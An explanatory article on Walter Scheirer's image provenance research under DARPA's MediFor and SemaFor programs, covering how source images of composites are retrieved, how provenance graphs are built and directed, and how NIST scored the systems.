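# Walter Scheirer's media forensics work under DARPA MediFor and SemaFor

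## What the two DARPA programs asked for and what Scheirer's group took on

Walter Scheirer is a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame who works on media forensics, the technical study of where images, video and audio come from and whether anyone has altered them. Between 2016 and 2024 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran two large forensics programs: Media Forensics (MediFor) and its successor, Semantic Forensics (SemaFor). Scheirer was an investigator on a Purdue-led team in both. The Notre Dame group's main contribution was image provenance analysis, which means finding the images related to a suspect image and reconstructing how people made each one from the others.

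### A picture with several parents

Scheirer, Daniel Moreira and four coauthors use a fake viral photo as a worked example in their chapter of the handbook *Multimedia Forensics* (Sencar, Verdoliva and Memon, 2022). The photo appears to show the rapper the Notorious B.I.G. with Kurt Cobain, the singer of Nirvana, and people shared it as proof of an unlikely friendship.

The suspect photo is the query, the image with which an analysis starts. Its background comes from a picture of Cobain, which is therefore the host. B.I.G. comes from a photo of him sitting in his car. That photo is a donor, an image from which someone copied an object or region, and the result of the pasting is a composite. The query is probably a crop of a larger composite that also contains the head of Tupac Shakur, another rapper, taken from a second donor. The crop and the larger picture are near duplicates, versions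 of the same image that differ by operations such as cropping, resizing or recoloring.

The example is hard because the crop removed Tupac. The photo he came from has nothing visible in common with the query, so comparing the query with every image on the web would never find it. An analyst has to find the larger composite first and use it to search again. The chapter includes such indirectly related images among those a good system should return.

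The result is a provenance graph, a diagram with images as nodes and arrows running from each source image to the image made from it. In this case it has five images and four arrows. The host and the two donors each point to the larger composite, which points to the query. The arrows can never form a loop, because no image is its own ancestor.

In slides on the project, Moreira, then a postdoctoral researcher at Notre Dame, split the work into filtering a huge image database down to the related pictures and then building the graph from them. A person can do both steps by hand with a reverse image search engine such as TinEye, but this is slow and doesn't always work. Another fake in the chapter shows Vladimir Putin pasted into a supposed NATO meeting. An ordinary reverse image search found the background photo but not the photo of Putin.

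### Two different questions about a fake

Most media forensics starts from a single file. *2020 MediFor Challenge Evaluation Overview* (Fiscus, Guan and colleagues, 2020) sorts the program's tasks by input. In "single file authenticity" tasks, a system receives one image or video and has to decide whether someone manipulated it and mark the altered region. In provenance tasks, it receives an image and a collection of about two million others.

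Single-image detectors look for traces that cameras and editing software leave in the pixels. The best-known trace is sensor noise. The pixels of a camera sensor differ slightly in how strongly they respond to light, which leaves the same faint pattern in every picture from that camera. A patch pasted in from another camera breaks this pattern. JPEG compression also leaves traces because it discards fine detail block by block, so a pasted region with a different save history has different rounding errors from its surroundings. Other methods examine the boundary of the pasted patch, where noise, sharpness or lighting may change abruptly.

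These methods are attractive because they need only the file, but the traces they look for are fragile, and social media platforms recompress and resize almost everything. In MediFor's last evaluation, in 2020, a detector from Purdue and the Politecnico di Milano came very close to the top score on the full set of 20,000 test images. Its area under the curve was 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of untouched images, it caught about 44% of the manipulated ones. Among systems that could decline to answer, the best scored 0.855 but responded to only 63% of the images.

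Provenance analysis depends instead on the collection it searches. It can place the original photos next to the fake, which is evidence anyone can check by eye, but only if the collection contains those photos. For example, no search could have found the picture of B.I.G. in his car if nobody had posted it.

### From family trees to provenance graphs

Researchers were studying images in groups before MediFor. In 2008, Kennedy and Chang built "visual migration maps" that linked near-duplicate images by detecting a fixed list of edits, such as cropping and added text. De Rosa and colleagues did something similar in 2010 by measuring how much statistical information pairs of images shared. Both approaches had to assume in advance which edits people might have made.

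In 2012, Dias and colleagues dropped the explicit list of edits with the image phylogeny tree, named after the family trees of biology. For every pair of images, their method adjusts one to resemble the other as closely as possible, then scores their similarity. It then links all the images into the single tree with the best total score. A year later they extended the method to forests, so that a collection of pictures showing similar things could have a separate tree for each group of near duplicates.

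A tree has one root, so it suits a photo that people have cropped and recolored many times, but not a composite. In *Media Forensics Challenge Image Provenance Evaluation and State-of-the-Art Analysis*, Jin, Lee and colleagues (2020) distinguish phylogeny, which allows one original, from provenance, whose graphs allow several. The distinction is not quite that sharp, since de Oliveira and colleagues had already modeled composites with two parents in 2015, using one tree each for the host, the donor and the composite. But the test sets of the time had no composites with more than two sources, and phylogeny researchers generally started with images already known to be related. DARPA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) coined the term "provenance analysis" for the wider task, in which a system has to find the related images before it can arrange them.

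### MediFor and the division of labor

DARPA started MediFor in 2016. It wrote on the program's page that the playing field "currently favors the manipulator." Unskilled people could alter pictures convincingly, while forensic tools were brittle and didn't scale, and each covered only part of the problem. The agency wanted one automated platform that would detect manipulations, describe how they were made, and weigh the evidence to judge the overall integrity of an image or video. Some teams built the individual detectors, others built the reasoning that combined them, and a third group of contractors produced test data.

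Purdue led one of the detector teams. Its August 2016 press release, *System might detect doctored images and videos for the military*, gives the grant as $4.4 million over four years. This was for the whole team of seven universities: Purdue, Notre Dame, New York University, the University of Southern California, the University of Campinas in Brazil, the University of Siena and the Politecnico di Milano. Edward Delp of Purdue was the principal investigator. Scheirer was one of three co-investigators at Notre Dame, with Kevin Bowyer and Patrick Flynn. Purdue's *Media Forensics Integrity Analytics* page gives the team's goal as tools for the "integrity, semantic consistency and evolutionary history" of images and videos. Notre Dame took on the work on evolutionary history.

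Scheirer had a background in biometrics as well as forensics. The University of Notre Dame's *Walter Scheirer* profile lists a PhD from the University of Colorado, a postdoctoral fellowship at Harvard and time as research director of Securics, a young company that made privacy-protecting biometric technology. Scheirer had also worked with Anderson Rocha, the team's investigator at Campinas, well before MediFor. In 2011 they published "Vision of the Unseen", a survey of image and video forensics, with Terrance Boult and Siome Goldenstein.

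NIST's records show fairly clearly who did what. Jin and colleagues list the provenance entrant in the 2020 evaluation as "the Notre Dame component of the Purdue team". Purdue and Milan jointly entered detectors of manipulated images and video, and New York University entered video systems under its own name. The detection scores above therefore belong to partner labs, not to Scheirer's group. Rocha coauthored much of the provenance work, so it wasn't Notre Dame's alone.

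Provenance was also a small part of the program. In 2020, only three teams took on both provenance tasks: Notre Dame, Columbia University (working with the company Kitware) and the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Twelve teams entered a total of 82 systems in the contest to detect manipulated images.

### How NIST tested the systems

Grading a provenance graph requires knowing the true graph, and even experts can rarely work out afterwards how somebody edited a picture. NIST and PAR Government, a company that DARPA paid to produce the test data, therefore had professional editors make the fakes with software that logged every step. The tests could not cover every combination of edits. Fiscus and colleagues calculated that testing all sequences of four edits, drawn from 70 types at two settings each with 125 examples, would take six billion images.

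The yearly evaluations began with the Nimble Challenge of 2017. Its development set for provenance has 65 queries and 11,040 images, which include images related to the queries and distractors, unrelated images that a system should leave out. The correct provenance graphs contain between two and 81 images, with an average of 13.6. Because the web is far larger than this set, Moreira, Scheirer and colleagues added a million more distractors from another part of NIST's data. Results on the expanded set are a better guide to real use.

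NIST renamed the contest the Media Forensics Challenge in 2018 and made it larger. That year's set has 3,300 queries for the search step and 897 for graph building. The search step uses a collection of over a million images. The set also marks which sources contributed only a small object to the query, so researchers can score those difficult cases separately. The 2019 set has 1,027 graph-building queries and almost twice as many types of edit. By 2020 the collection had reached two million images, with 5,926 queries.

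For the search step the main score is recall at k (R@k), the share of the truly related images that appear among the first k results. For graphs there are two scores from 0 to 1, vertex overlap for the images and edge overlap for the links:

vertex overlap = 2 × (images in both graphs) / (images in the true graph + images in the computed graph)

Edge overlap applies the same formula to arrows, so a system that finds nearly all the right images can still score lower here if it gets much of their history wrong. Suppose a system analyzes the B.I.G. photo and misses the picture of Tupac. It finds four of the five images and adds no wrong ones, so its vertex overlap is 2 × 4 / (5 + 4), or 0.89. It also draws an arrow from the B.I.G. donor straight to the query, skipping the larger composite. It has then drawn three arrows, two of which match the four true ones, so its edge overlap is 2 × 2 / (4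 + 3), or 0.57.

NIST scored graph building in two tests. In the oracle test, the system starts from a perfect set of related images. In the end-to-end test, it starts from its own search results, which leave out some related images and include unrelated ones. The end-to-end scores are the relevant ones for someone who has only a suspicious photo.

These graphs all come from editors who were making fakes to order, so the scores may not fully carry over to the open web. But Jin and colleagues point out that the existing alternatives, including a set of real cases that the Notre Dame group gathered from Reddit, had no distractors and so couldn't test the search step.

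### SemaFor and what became of it

SemaFor followed in 2020. According to DARPA's *SemaFor* page, a forger with a little more data, computing power or development effort can often fool a detector that relies on statistical fingerprints. The program therefore targeted errors of meaning, such as mismatched earrings in the faces that image generators produced at the time. A defender needed to find only one such mistake, so a forger would have to get every detail right.

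SemaFor called for three kinds of algorithms. Detection algorithms would determine whether someone had generated or manipulated a piece of media, attribution algorithms would infer whether it came from a particular person or organization, and characterization algorithms would assess whether its purpose was malicious. The scope now included text, audio and combinations of media, such as a news story with photos and a video. When it announced the contractors, DARPA (2021) named Purdue as one of four leaders of algorithm teams, alongside Kitware, SRI International and the University of California, Berkeley.

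Purdue's team was called DISCOVER, short for "A Data-Driven Integrated Approach for Semantic Inconsistencies Verification". Purdue's *DISCOVER* page lists Scheirer, Bowyer and Tim Weninger from Notre Dame among the investigators. Campinas, Milan and Siena remained from the MediFor team, the University of Naples Federico II joined, and New York University and the University of Southern California were no longer listed. In these years Scheirer's group extended its provenance methods to memes and scientific papers.

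DARPA's approach of looking for semantic errors depended on generators continuing to make them, and that assumption has held up poorly. Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues (2026) observe in *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* that newer systems increasingly produce content without the old giveaways.

In SemaFor's final phase, DARPA opened a public catalog of the program's software and a series of open contests called AI FORCE, and announced both in *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (2024). The program ended that September, according to DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025), and the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes, agreed to take over AI FORCE. In May 2025 the company Aptima won a contract to find commercial uses for the tools, according to Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media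 forensics to market amid deepfake surge*.

The institute has since helped run a series of contests called SAFE. Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues set the difficulty of the easiest task in the synthetic speech contest so that two SemaFor detectors would each score 0.83 in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real clips passed (*Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge*, 2025). They opened the contest to all researchers, whereas SemaFor's own audio evaluations had admitted only its contractors. The winning entry, from Milan, caught 79% of the raw synthetic clips but only 39% after the organizers had disguised them with car noise, echo or re-recording through the air. A Milan team that included Paolo Bestagini, an investigator on both Purdue-led projects, also won the 2026 contest on edited images, according to Politecnico di Milano's *ISPL-Realynx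 Ranks First Across All Tasks in SAFE 2026 Image Forensics Challenge*. The speech, video and image-editing contests are all limited to the single-file question, so entrants do not have to find the pictures that a fake came from.

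## Finding the images a suspect picture was made from

Finding those source pictures is the first half of provenance analysis. Scheirer's group built its own search engine for this step because most image search tools return pictures that look like the query image as a whole or show the same kind of thing. Someone who searches with a photo of a dog usually wants other dogs, preferably a varied set. But a provenance search for the fake photo of the Notorious B.I.G. and Kurt Cobain has to return the exact photo of B.I.G. in his car, not pictures of other people sitting in cars.

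Overall resemblance is often enough to find the host, because it shares most of its content with the composite. A donor may share only a hand or a bird and otherwise look nothing like the composite. In *Provenance Filtering for Multimedia Phylogeny*, Pinto, Moreira and colleagues (2017) measured the difference by hiding the sources of 288 composites among a million other images. The first ten results of their basic search included 99.65% of the hosts but only 63% of the donors. This search compared small details rather than whole pictures, so a search by overall resemblance would probably have done worse.

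No single search can find a source image that shares nothing with the query, such as the photo of Tupac Shakur in the B.I.G. case.

### From keypoints to a ranked list

The group's system first extracts keypoints from every image in the collection. A keypoint is a distinctive spot, such as a corner or a blob, that software can find again after someone resizes or rotates the picture. The group mostly used a standard method called SURF (Speeded-Up Robust Features), which describes the surroundings of each keypoint with 64 numbers. The same spot in two versions of a photo gets nearly the same numbers, so the system can match the spot across versions.

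Storing 64 four-byte numbers for each of 1,000 keypoints takes 256 kB per image, or 2.56 terabytes for ten million images. The handbook of Sencar and colleagues gives 25 terabytes for this example, about ten times what its own figures imply. A fast search needs the data in working memory, and even 2.56 terabytes is far more than most computers can hold there.

The system therefore compresses the descriptions with optimized product quantization, which cuts each list of 64 numbers into shorter pieces and replaces each piece with the code of the closest entry in a small table of typical values. The system learns these tables in advance from a sample of the images, along with a rotation of the data that makes the pieces fit the tables better. If it cuts each list into eight pieces and gives each piece a one-byte code, a keypoint takes 8 bytes instead of 256, and the descriptions for all ten million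 images fit into about 80 gigabytes. The compression loses some precision, since two slightly different keypoints can end up with the same codes.

The system then builds an index by grouping keypoints with similar descriptions into bins and recording which image each keypoint came from. For each keypoint in a query image, it searches only the matching bin and the bins next to it, and retrieves the closest matches. Each match counts as one vote for the image it came from, and the system ranks the images by their votes.

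The group took some time to find an index that worked at this scale. Pinto and colleagues used search trees, which needed 66 gigabytes of memory for a million images with only about 500 keypoints each. They also tried a simple form of product quantization, but it didn't scale to a million images. A year later, in *Image Provenance Analysis at Scale*, Moreira, Bharati and colleagues (2018) ran an optimized form of product quantization on graphics processors, which let them index 5,000 keypoints per image, about five billion in total.

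The number of keypoints matters most for small objects. If keypoints were spread evenly, an object covering 2% of a picture would get 100 out of 5,000 but only ten out of 500, and ten possible votes are easily lost among accidental matches.

### Plain regions and small donors

A standard keypoint detector selects points with strong local contrast, so it puts many on a patterned shirt and few or none on skin, sky or a blank wall. If a forger copies a plain region, the search may have nothing to match.

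Moreira and colleagues addressed this with distributed keypoints. Their detector takes the 2,500 strongest points in an image, as usual. It then adds the 2,500 next strongest that don't overlap with a point it has already chosen. In a photo of a hand against a plain background, the standard detector found almost no points on the skin of the wrist, while the distributed version covered it.

Small donors are also hard to find because most of the query's keypoints lie on the background, so most votes go to the host and its near duplicates. Pinto and colleagues addressed this with context incorporation, which uses the host to find the parts of the query that the host doesn't match. The system takes the best match from a first search and aligns it with the query, using the 25 best pairs of matching keypoints. It then subtracts one picture from the other and removes stray specks, leaving a mask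 over the regions where the two differ, which are probably the pasted objects. Finally, it searches again using only the keypoints inside the mask and merges the two lists of results.

In the fake NATO meeting, the first search returns the background photo, the mask isolates Vladimir Putin, and the second search puts the photo of Putin first. Across the 288 test composites, the second search raised the share of donors in the first ten results only modestly, from 63% to 67.71%. On a harder NIST set from 2017, the share was 25.49% both before and after the second search. That set had only 16 composites, so the exact figure means little, but Pinto and colleagues plausibly attribute the lack of progress to smaller, more realistic pasted objects that the masks captured poorly.

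### Using a retrieved image to locate the forgery

The same comparison can also show an analyst where a picture was altered. Brogan, Bestagini and colleagues (2017), in *Spotting the Difference*, built a system that searches for a near duplicate of the suspect picture, lines the two up and produces a heat map of the differences. To choose among 100 search results, it computes for each one the 3×3 matrix F that maps the result onto the query, and scores how little adjustment this takes:

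alignment score = 1 / (‖F‖ × ‖F⁻¹‖)

Here ‖F‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of F, and F⁻¹ is the reverse mapping. A result that already lines up perfectly scores 1/3, the highest possible value. The score falls as F has to stretch or shift the picture more.

Brogan and colleagues tried five ways of comparing the aligned pair. One blurs both pictures slightly and subtracts them, so small misalignments don't show up as differences. Another compares the sensor noise patch by patch, since the untouched parts of both pictures come from the same camera. They tested all five on the 288 composites, again among a million distractors, and compared them with 13 methods that examine only the suspect file. Even the weakest of the five, the noise comparison, did 44% better than the best single-file method.

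The comparison was uneven because the single-file methods were not given the original, but it does show how useful a retrieved original is. Copies from the web also differ from the original in ways unrelated to forgery, and no comparison method was best at handling all of these differences. The blurred subtraction worked best with added noise but did worse when colors shifted. A measure of local structure handled color shifts better. The approach fails if the collection has no original or near duplicate, although a low alignment score can be a sign of this.

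### Sources that share nothing with the query

Context incorporation still starts from the query's own content, so it cannot find the photo of Tupac. Moreira and colleagues added iterative filtering, which uses the results of one search as queries for the next. The system first sets aside near duplicates of the query, which it recognizes by a high alignment score, because searching with them would mostly return the same images again. It then searches with the remaining results, which are likely to be donors, and this can find the photo that a donor was itself made from. The system can repeat this for several rounds before merging all the lists into one.

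The handbook uses the B.I.G. case to explain why iterative filtering is necessary, but the rule for near duplicates could make the method fail on that case. The system can find the photo of Tupac only by searching with the larger composite, which is itself a near duplicate of the query. The method works here only if the cropping lowers the alignment score enough for the system to search with the composite anyway.

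Repeated searching is also slow. In *Efficient and Accurate Image Provenance Analysis*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead look up image relationships already stored in the database, because similarity search still misses heavily modified pictures.

### Checking that the keypoints form an object

Vote counts don't reflect where the keypoints are, so an unrelated photo with a hundred accidental matches scattered across the frame can outrank a donor with fifty genuine matches on one small bird. Brogan, Moreira and colleagues (2019) addressed this in *Dynamic Spatial Verification for Large-Scale Object-Level Image Retrieval*. Their method, OS2OS ("Objects in Scene to Objects in Scene"), requires matched keypoints to fit the layout of an object.

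For each candidate image, the system computes the average position of the query keypoints that have a match there, giving more weight to better matches. This point is a rough guess at the center of the shared object. The system then uses each match to predict where that center should lie in the candidate, based on how the keypoint's size and rotation differ between the two images. Suppose a keypoint on the bird's beak lies 40 pixels to the left of the center in the query. If the bird is twice as large in the candidate and has the same orientation, the center should be 80 pixels to the right of the beak.

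Genuine matches on a rigid object all predict nearly the same point, while accidental ones scatter. The system divides the candidate image into a grid, collects the predictions that fall into the same cell and treats each such cluster as a possible shared object. It then gives the cluster a score:

OS2OS score = centrality × angle coherence × log(number of matches)

Centrality is high when the predictions lie close together. Angle coherence is 1 / (1 + the standard deviation of the rotation angles), so it equals 1 when every keypoint has rotated by the same amount. The logarithm lowers the scores of clusters with very few matches but gives large objects only a limited advantage over small ones.

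The method doesn't require an analyst to draw a box around the suspicious object first, which matters because analysts often don't know which object that is. It also requires no training, and on a single processor core it ranked nearly 400 images with 1.8 million keypoints in ten seconds.

### How many of the related images the system found

Moreira and colleagues tested their search on the 65 queries in NIST's 2017 development set, with the million extra distractors. The figures are recall at k, averaged over the queries.

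| System | R@50 | R@100 | R@200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 keypoints, search trees | 0.609 | 0.633 | 0.649 |
| 2,000 keypoints, compressed index | 0.713 | 0.722 | 0.738 |
| 5,000 keypoints, compressed index | 0.876 | 0.881 | 0.883 |
| 5,000 distributed keypoints | 0.882 | 0.895 | 0.899 |
| 5,000 keypoints, iterative filtering | 0.895 | 0.901 | 0.919 |
| 5,000 distributed keypoints, iterative filtering | 0.907 | 0.912 | 0.923 |

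R@50 rose from 0.609 to 0.907, and about nine-tenths of that gain came from the new index and the larger number of keypoints. Distributed keypoints and iterative filtering, the two ideas designed specifically for provenance, added little on this set. In the paper's text, the improvement from distributed keypoints is "almost 7%", but the table shows a rise from 0.876 to 0.882, which is 0.7%. Iterative filtering added another 0.025 and made the search four times slower. The extra search time may be worthwhile for an investigator with one important photo, but hardly for a platform that checks every upload.

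The 2018 challenge was a harder test, with 3,300 queries. The best system from the 2017 test found only 77% of the related images in its first 50 results. By then the group had also begun to use learned features. It had avoided neural networks at first because they were slow and there were too few realistic forgeries to train them on. DELF (Deep Local Features) is a ready-made network that picks out and describes keypoints, so the group did not have to train one on forgeries. *Fast Local Spatial Verification for Feature-Agnostic Large-Scale Image Retrieval* (Brogan, Bharati and colleagues, 2021) reports the results, and the handbook reprints them with separate figures for images that were the source of only a small object in the query.

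| System | All related images, R@50 | All related images, R@200 | Small donors, R@50 | Small donors, R@200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SURF, distributed keypoints, iterative filtering | 77% | 82% | 28% | 42% |
| SURF, distributed keypoints, OS2OS | 83% | 84% | 45% | 52% |
| DELF, iterative filtering | 87% | 91% | 41% | 49% |
| DELF, OS2OS | 91% | 95% | 51% | 55% |

Combining DELF with OS2OS raised R@50 from 77% to 91%. DELF with iterative filtering beat SURF with OS2OS on related images overall, but it did worse on small donors, where the layout check matters more. Small donors are much harder to find than hosts and near duplicates, which raise the overall figures. The best system found only 51% of small donors in its first 50 results and 55% in its first 200, so looking further down the list barely helps.

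DELF is also slow. In the timing tests from 2019, it took about 60 seconds per image on an ordinary processor, while SURF took 0.06 seconds. At those speeds, a single processor would need almost two years to extract the keypoints of a million images with DELF and about 17 hours with SURF. Graphics processors shorten these times, but the difference in speed helps explain why the group kept developing the SURF version.

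Recall was much lower on pictures that people had made for fun. In 2019, Brogan and colleagues pooled the images from 185 "Photoshop battles" on Reddit, in which users compete to alter the same photo. They used one image from each battle as a query and counted the rest of that battle as related. R@50 was 0.317 with SURF alone and 0.479 with DELF and OS2OS. The test itself explains part of this shortfall. Some entries in a battle are jokes on the original, such as a photo of someone who resembles the person in it, and share no pixels with it, so no method that matches keypoints could find them. Even so, the 0.479 result is a reason not to expect 91% on the open web.

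### What an empty result means

A search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the picture is authentic.

If the search finds the host but misses the donor, comparing the suspect picture with the host will usually still reveal the pasted object, and the investigator only fails to learn where it came from. A fake is harder to expose if nobody ever posted its background photo, because only the donor could then reveal it. Suppose an investigator checks 200 pictures with unposted backgrounds, half containing a small pasted object and half untouched. If every donor is in the collection and the search finds 55% of them, it exposes 55 fakes and misses 45, so 31% of the 145 pictures with no donor found are fakes. This also assumes that someone looks through all 200 search results for every picture and recognizes the donor.

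If only half the donors are in the collection, the share of fakes among the pictures with no result rises to about 42%. Better keypoints or a better index could recover some of the donors that the search missed, but not donors that aren't in the collection.

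## Working out which image came first

A search returns a ranked list of images, but not the order in which people made them. To build the provenance graph, the system has to work out which images are directly related and which one in each pair is the parent. Identifying the parent has turned out to be much harder than finding the related pairs.

### Linking the images

The method that Moreira and colleagues published in 2018 compares the images in pairs. For each pair, the software matches keypoints, then uses two of the matches to calculate the shift, rotation and change of scale that would map those two points from one image to the other. It applies the same transformation to the other matched points and discards the matches that don't line up. The number of remaining matches is the pair's similarity score.

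Distractors have few or no consistent matches, so the system can remove them at this stage. It compares the query with everything first, then continues only from images that matched strongly, which avoids comparing distractors with each other. With 50 search results, 40 of them distractors, this cuts the number of comparisons from 1,275 to 495. (Moreira and colleagues give 795, but their own formula yields 495.)

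The simplest way to turn the scores into a graph is a maximum spanning tree, which links related images without showing which came first. The program goes through the pairs from the most matches to the fewest and links each pair, unless the two images are already connected through others. Suppose A and B share 900 matches, B and C share 700, and A and C share 500. The program links A with B and B with C, then skips A and C. This works if each further edit reduces the number of matches, so that direct relatives share the most.

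### Telling parent from child

To find the direction, the system transforms image A to look like image B, then B to look like A, and compares the two fits. It first uses the matched keypoints to warp A onto B. It then cuts out the rectangle around the matched points in each picture and recolors A's patch so that its pixel values have the same distribution as B's. Finally, it measures the fit by mutual information, which is how much the pixel values in one patch reveal about the values at the same positions in the other:

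MI = Σ p(x, y) × log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of pixel values x and y from 0 to 255. The term p(x, y) is the share of positions where the first patch has value x and the second has value y, while p(x) is the share of pixels with value x in the first patch and p(y) is the share with value y in the second. If both patches are half black and half white and the black halves coincide, the mutual information is 1 bit, with base-2 logarithms. If a black pixel in one patch is equally likely to lie over black or white in the other, the mutual information is 0.

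The formula gives the same value if the patches are swapped, so the two fits differ only because the system warps and recolors a different image each time. A is probably the parent if turning A into B works better than turning B into A, because editing usually destroys information. For example, shrinking a photo reproduces a half-size copy almost exactly, but enlarging the copy gives a blurry version of the photo.

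When an edit is reversible, this rule provides little evidence of which image came first. If someone brightens a photo slightly, darkening the copy restores the original almost perfectly, so both directions fit about equally well.

Moreira and colleagues combined the keypoint scores and mutual information in a method called clustered graph construction. The method starts a cluster with the query and the image that best matches it. The next candidate joins if its number of matches with the last image added is within one standard deviation of the cluster's average. The method links the cluster into a single chain and gives the whole chain the direction that most of its links indicate. When a candidate doesn't fit, the method closes the cluster and starts a new branch from the image in the graph with the most matches to the leftover images.

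The chain rule assumes that each near duplicate comes from the previous one. This works when one person makes a sequence of edits, but not when ten people each edit the same original, because the true graph is then a star.

### Scoring a graph

Vertex overlap and edge overlap compare the images and the arrows of a computed graph with the true ones. A third score combines them:

combined overlap = 2 × (shared images + shared arrows) / (all images and arrows in both graphs)

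Suppose the true graph has the images Q, A, B, C and D, with arrows from A to B, B to Q, C to Q and D to C. A system returns Q, A, B, C and a distractor X, with arrows from A to B, Q to B, C to Q and X to A.

- Four images are in both graphs, so vertex overlap is 2 × 4 / (5 + 5) = 0.80.
- Two arrows are the same, so edge overlap is 2 × 2 / (4 + 4) = 0.50.
- Combined overlap is 2 × (4 + 2) / (10 + 8) = 0.67.

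The system linked B and Q correctly but reversed the direction. If the scoring ignores direction, three links are right and edge overlap rises to 0.75. High scores are therefore easier to achieve when direction is ignored, and undirected scores aren't comparable with directed ones.

### The 2018 results

Moreira and colleagues tested their methods on the 65 queries of NIST's 2017 development set. These are the results with SURF keypoints.

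| Method and test | Vertex overlap | Edge overlap | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed (mutual information), end-to-end | 0.853 | 0.353 | 0.613 |
| Directed (mutual information), oracle | 0.931 | 0.124 | 0.546 |
| Undirected (spanning tree), end-to-end | 0.638 | 0.429 | 0.537 |
| Undirected (spanning tree), oracle | 0.933 | 0.256 | 0.609 |

The oracle test supplies a perfect set of images, yet its edge overlap was only 0.124, compared with 0.353 when the images came from the search. Moreira and colleagues explain that a fuller set offers more chances to link the wrong images. Ten related images, for example, form 45 pairs, and a tree uses only nine of them. But the search missed only about 9% of the related images on average, so the fuller set can hardly account for such a large drop.

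The group also collected 184 "Photoshop battles" from Reddit, with 10,421 images in total, to test the system on pictures not made for a forensics program. It inferred the ground-truth graphs from the comment threads by treating a picture posted in reply to another as an edit of it. Some arrows in these graphs may be wrong, since a user can reply to one edit but start from the original photo.

Directed edge overlap on this set was only 0.037, even in an oracle test. (The number of queries is 100 in the results table but 184 in the text.) Some ancestors were missing from the threads, and some entries were jokes that shared no pixels with the original. Reversible edits are another problem. Moreira and colleagues blame them for a similar failure on a professional artist's composites (directed edge overlap of 0.102).

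The chain rule probably hurt results on Reddit, where most entries are direct edits of the first photo. A chain can pass through that photo only once, so it can include at most two of the photo's links. The spanning tree can link every direct edit to the first photo, and it scored 0.156, although that score ignores the direction of the links.

### Dates and other metadata

Image files often contain metadata, such as the date, the camera model and the editing software. *Beyond Pixels* (Bharati, Moreira and colleagues, 2018) uses this metadata to work out which image came first when the pixels alone can't show it. In one example, two photos of the same scene are identical except that one contains a male lion. Someone could have pasted the lion in or removed it, but the photo without the lion has the earlier date, so the lion was added.

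Their method uses votes to decide which image in each pair is the parent. An image gets a vote if its date is earlier, if it has location data, camera data or a thumbnail that the other lacks, or if only the other file has traces of editing software. If the locations, cameras or thumbnails match, both images get a vote. The system links the images by their content and uses the votes only to choose the direction of each link.

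In the oracle test on NIST's data, edge overlap rose from 0.124 to 0.445. Since the links were the same, mutual information must have reversed most of the correct ones. Choosing directions at random would have scored about 0.22 or better. With metadata, the perfect image set also gave better edges than the imperfect one, as one would expect. This suggests that the odd result of 2018 came mainly from wrong directions, not from the number of possible links.

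The end-to-end score rose much less, from 0.353 to 0.384. In both tests, using dates alone scored slightly higher than using all the rules together. Metadata was useless for finding the links, as a version that ignored image content had an end-to-end edge overlap of 0.009.

Reddit and its image hosts strip most metadata, so Bharati and colleagues used post times instead, and edge overlap rose from 0.037 to 0.085. A reply always comes after the post it answers, so post times should give the right direction for nearly every true link. Most of the remaining errors are therefore probably wrong links, which dates can't correct.

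A forger can also delete or fake metadata, so Bharati and colleagues recommend using it only to supplement image content. They note, however, that hosting sites may keep the original data and could use it themselves or hand it over under a legal order.

### Training networks to recognize edits

Keypoint descriptions barely change between versions of a picture, which helps find near duplicates but not put them in order. Bharati, Moreira and colleagues therefore trained a network to measure how far apart two versions are (*Learning Transformation-Aware Embeddings for Image Forensics*, 2020).

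Each training example consists of four small patches: an original a, an edited version p, a further edited version p′ and an unrelated patch n. The network turns each patch into 256 numbers, and training pushes the distances d between them into this order:

d(a, p) < d(a, p′) < d(a, n)

If the less edited version, p, isn't closer to a than the more edited version, p′, by a set margin, the network is penalized by max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, p′) + margin), where d is distance. Similar penalties keep the unrelated patch farthest away. The group made about 350,000 training patches by applying random sequences of edits to ordinary photos, so it didn't need a large set of real forgeries.

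In the oracle test, the method's undirected edge overlap was 0.66, only slightly higher than the 0.65 for SURF keypoints and 0.61 for a standard object-recognition network. Its vertex overlap was 1.00, but any spanning tree that includes every image it receives gets that score in an oracle test. The method also does not give the edges a direction.

The SURF result is higher than the 0.256 that the 2018 paper reported for nearly the same test on the same 65 queries. Lai and colleagues later got a similarly low 0.226 when they ran the 2018 system on a larger NIST set. The scores evidently depend a lot on implementation details, so small differences between papers are hard to interpret.

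A rival method from Shih-Fu Chang's group at Columbia University made more progress in working out which image came first. Chang had earlier worked with Kennedy on the 2008 migration maps described in *Internet Image Archaeology*. *Discovering Image Manipulation History by Pairwise Relation and Forensics Tools* (Karaman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) presents the new system, which brings single-file detection into provenance analysis. One network estimates how manipulated each image looks, and another compares patches from two images to estimate which derives from the other. The system averages the two scores, picks the most likely original in each group of near duplicates and builds a directed tree from it. It then connects the groups through their best-matching images, which are probably composites and their sources.

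Moreira, Scheirer and their coauthors compare this method with the official Purdue–Notre Dame entries in NIST's challenges in their chapter of the handbook edited by Sencar and colleagues. The method's end-to-end edge overlap was 0.40 on the 2018 data, against 0.27 for the official entry, and 0.42 against 0.30 on the 2019 data. On Reddit, the method scored 0.21, more than twice what Scheirer's group got with post times.

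That Reddit figure may be hard to reproduce. In *Image Provenance Analysis via Graph Encoding with Vision Transformer*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) combined the keypoint matching and manipulation scores from the Columbia method and got only 0.097. They tested on a different selection of the Reddit graphs, without the complete system, so their result doesn't directly refute the figure.

Their own method, which Anderson Rocha of Campinas coauthored, reached 0.139 on the same selection. It infers directions from the whole graph instead of one pair at a time. A network gives each image a position e in an abstract space, along with positions s and t for an imaginary first original and an imaginary final version. Image i counts as the parent of image j if it lies farther toward the original end:

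(eᵢ − eⱼ) · (s − t) > 0

Zhang and colleagues still link the images with a spanning tree, which can't represent every history. One of their NIST sets has graphs with up to 56 arrows but no more than 44 images. A tree of 44 images has only 43 links, so it would miss at least 13 of those arrows.

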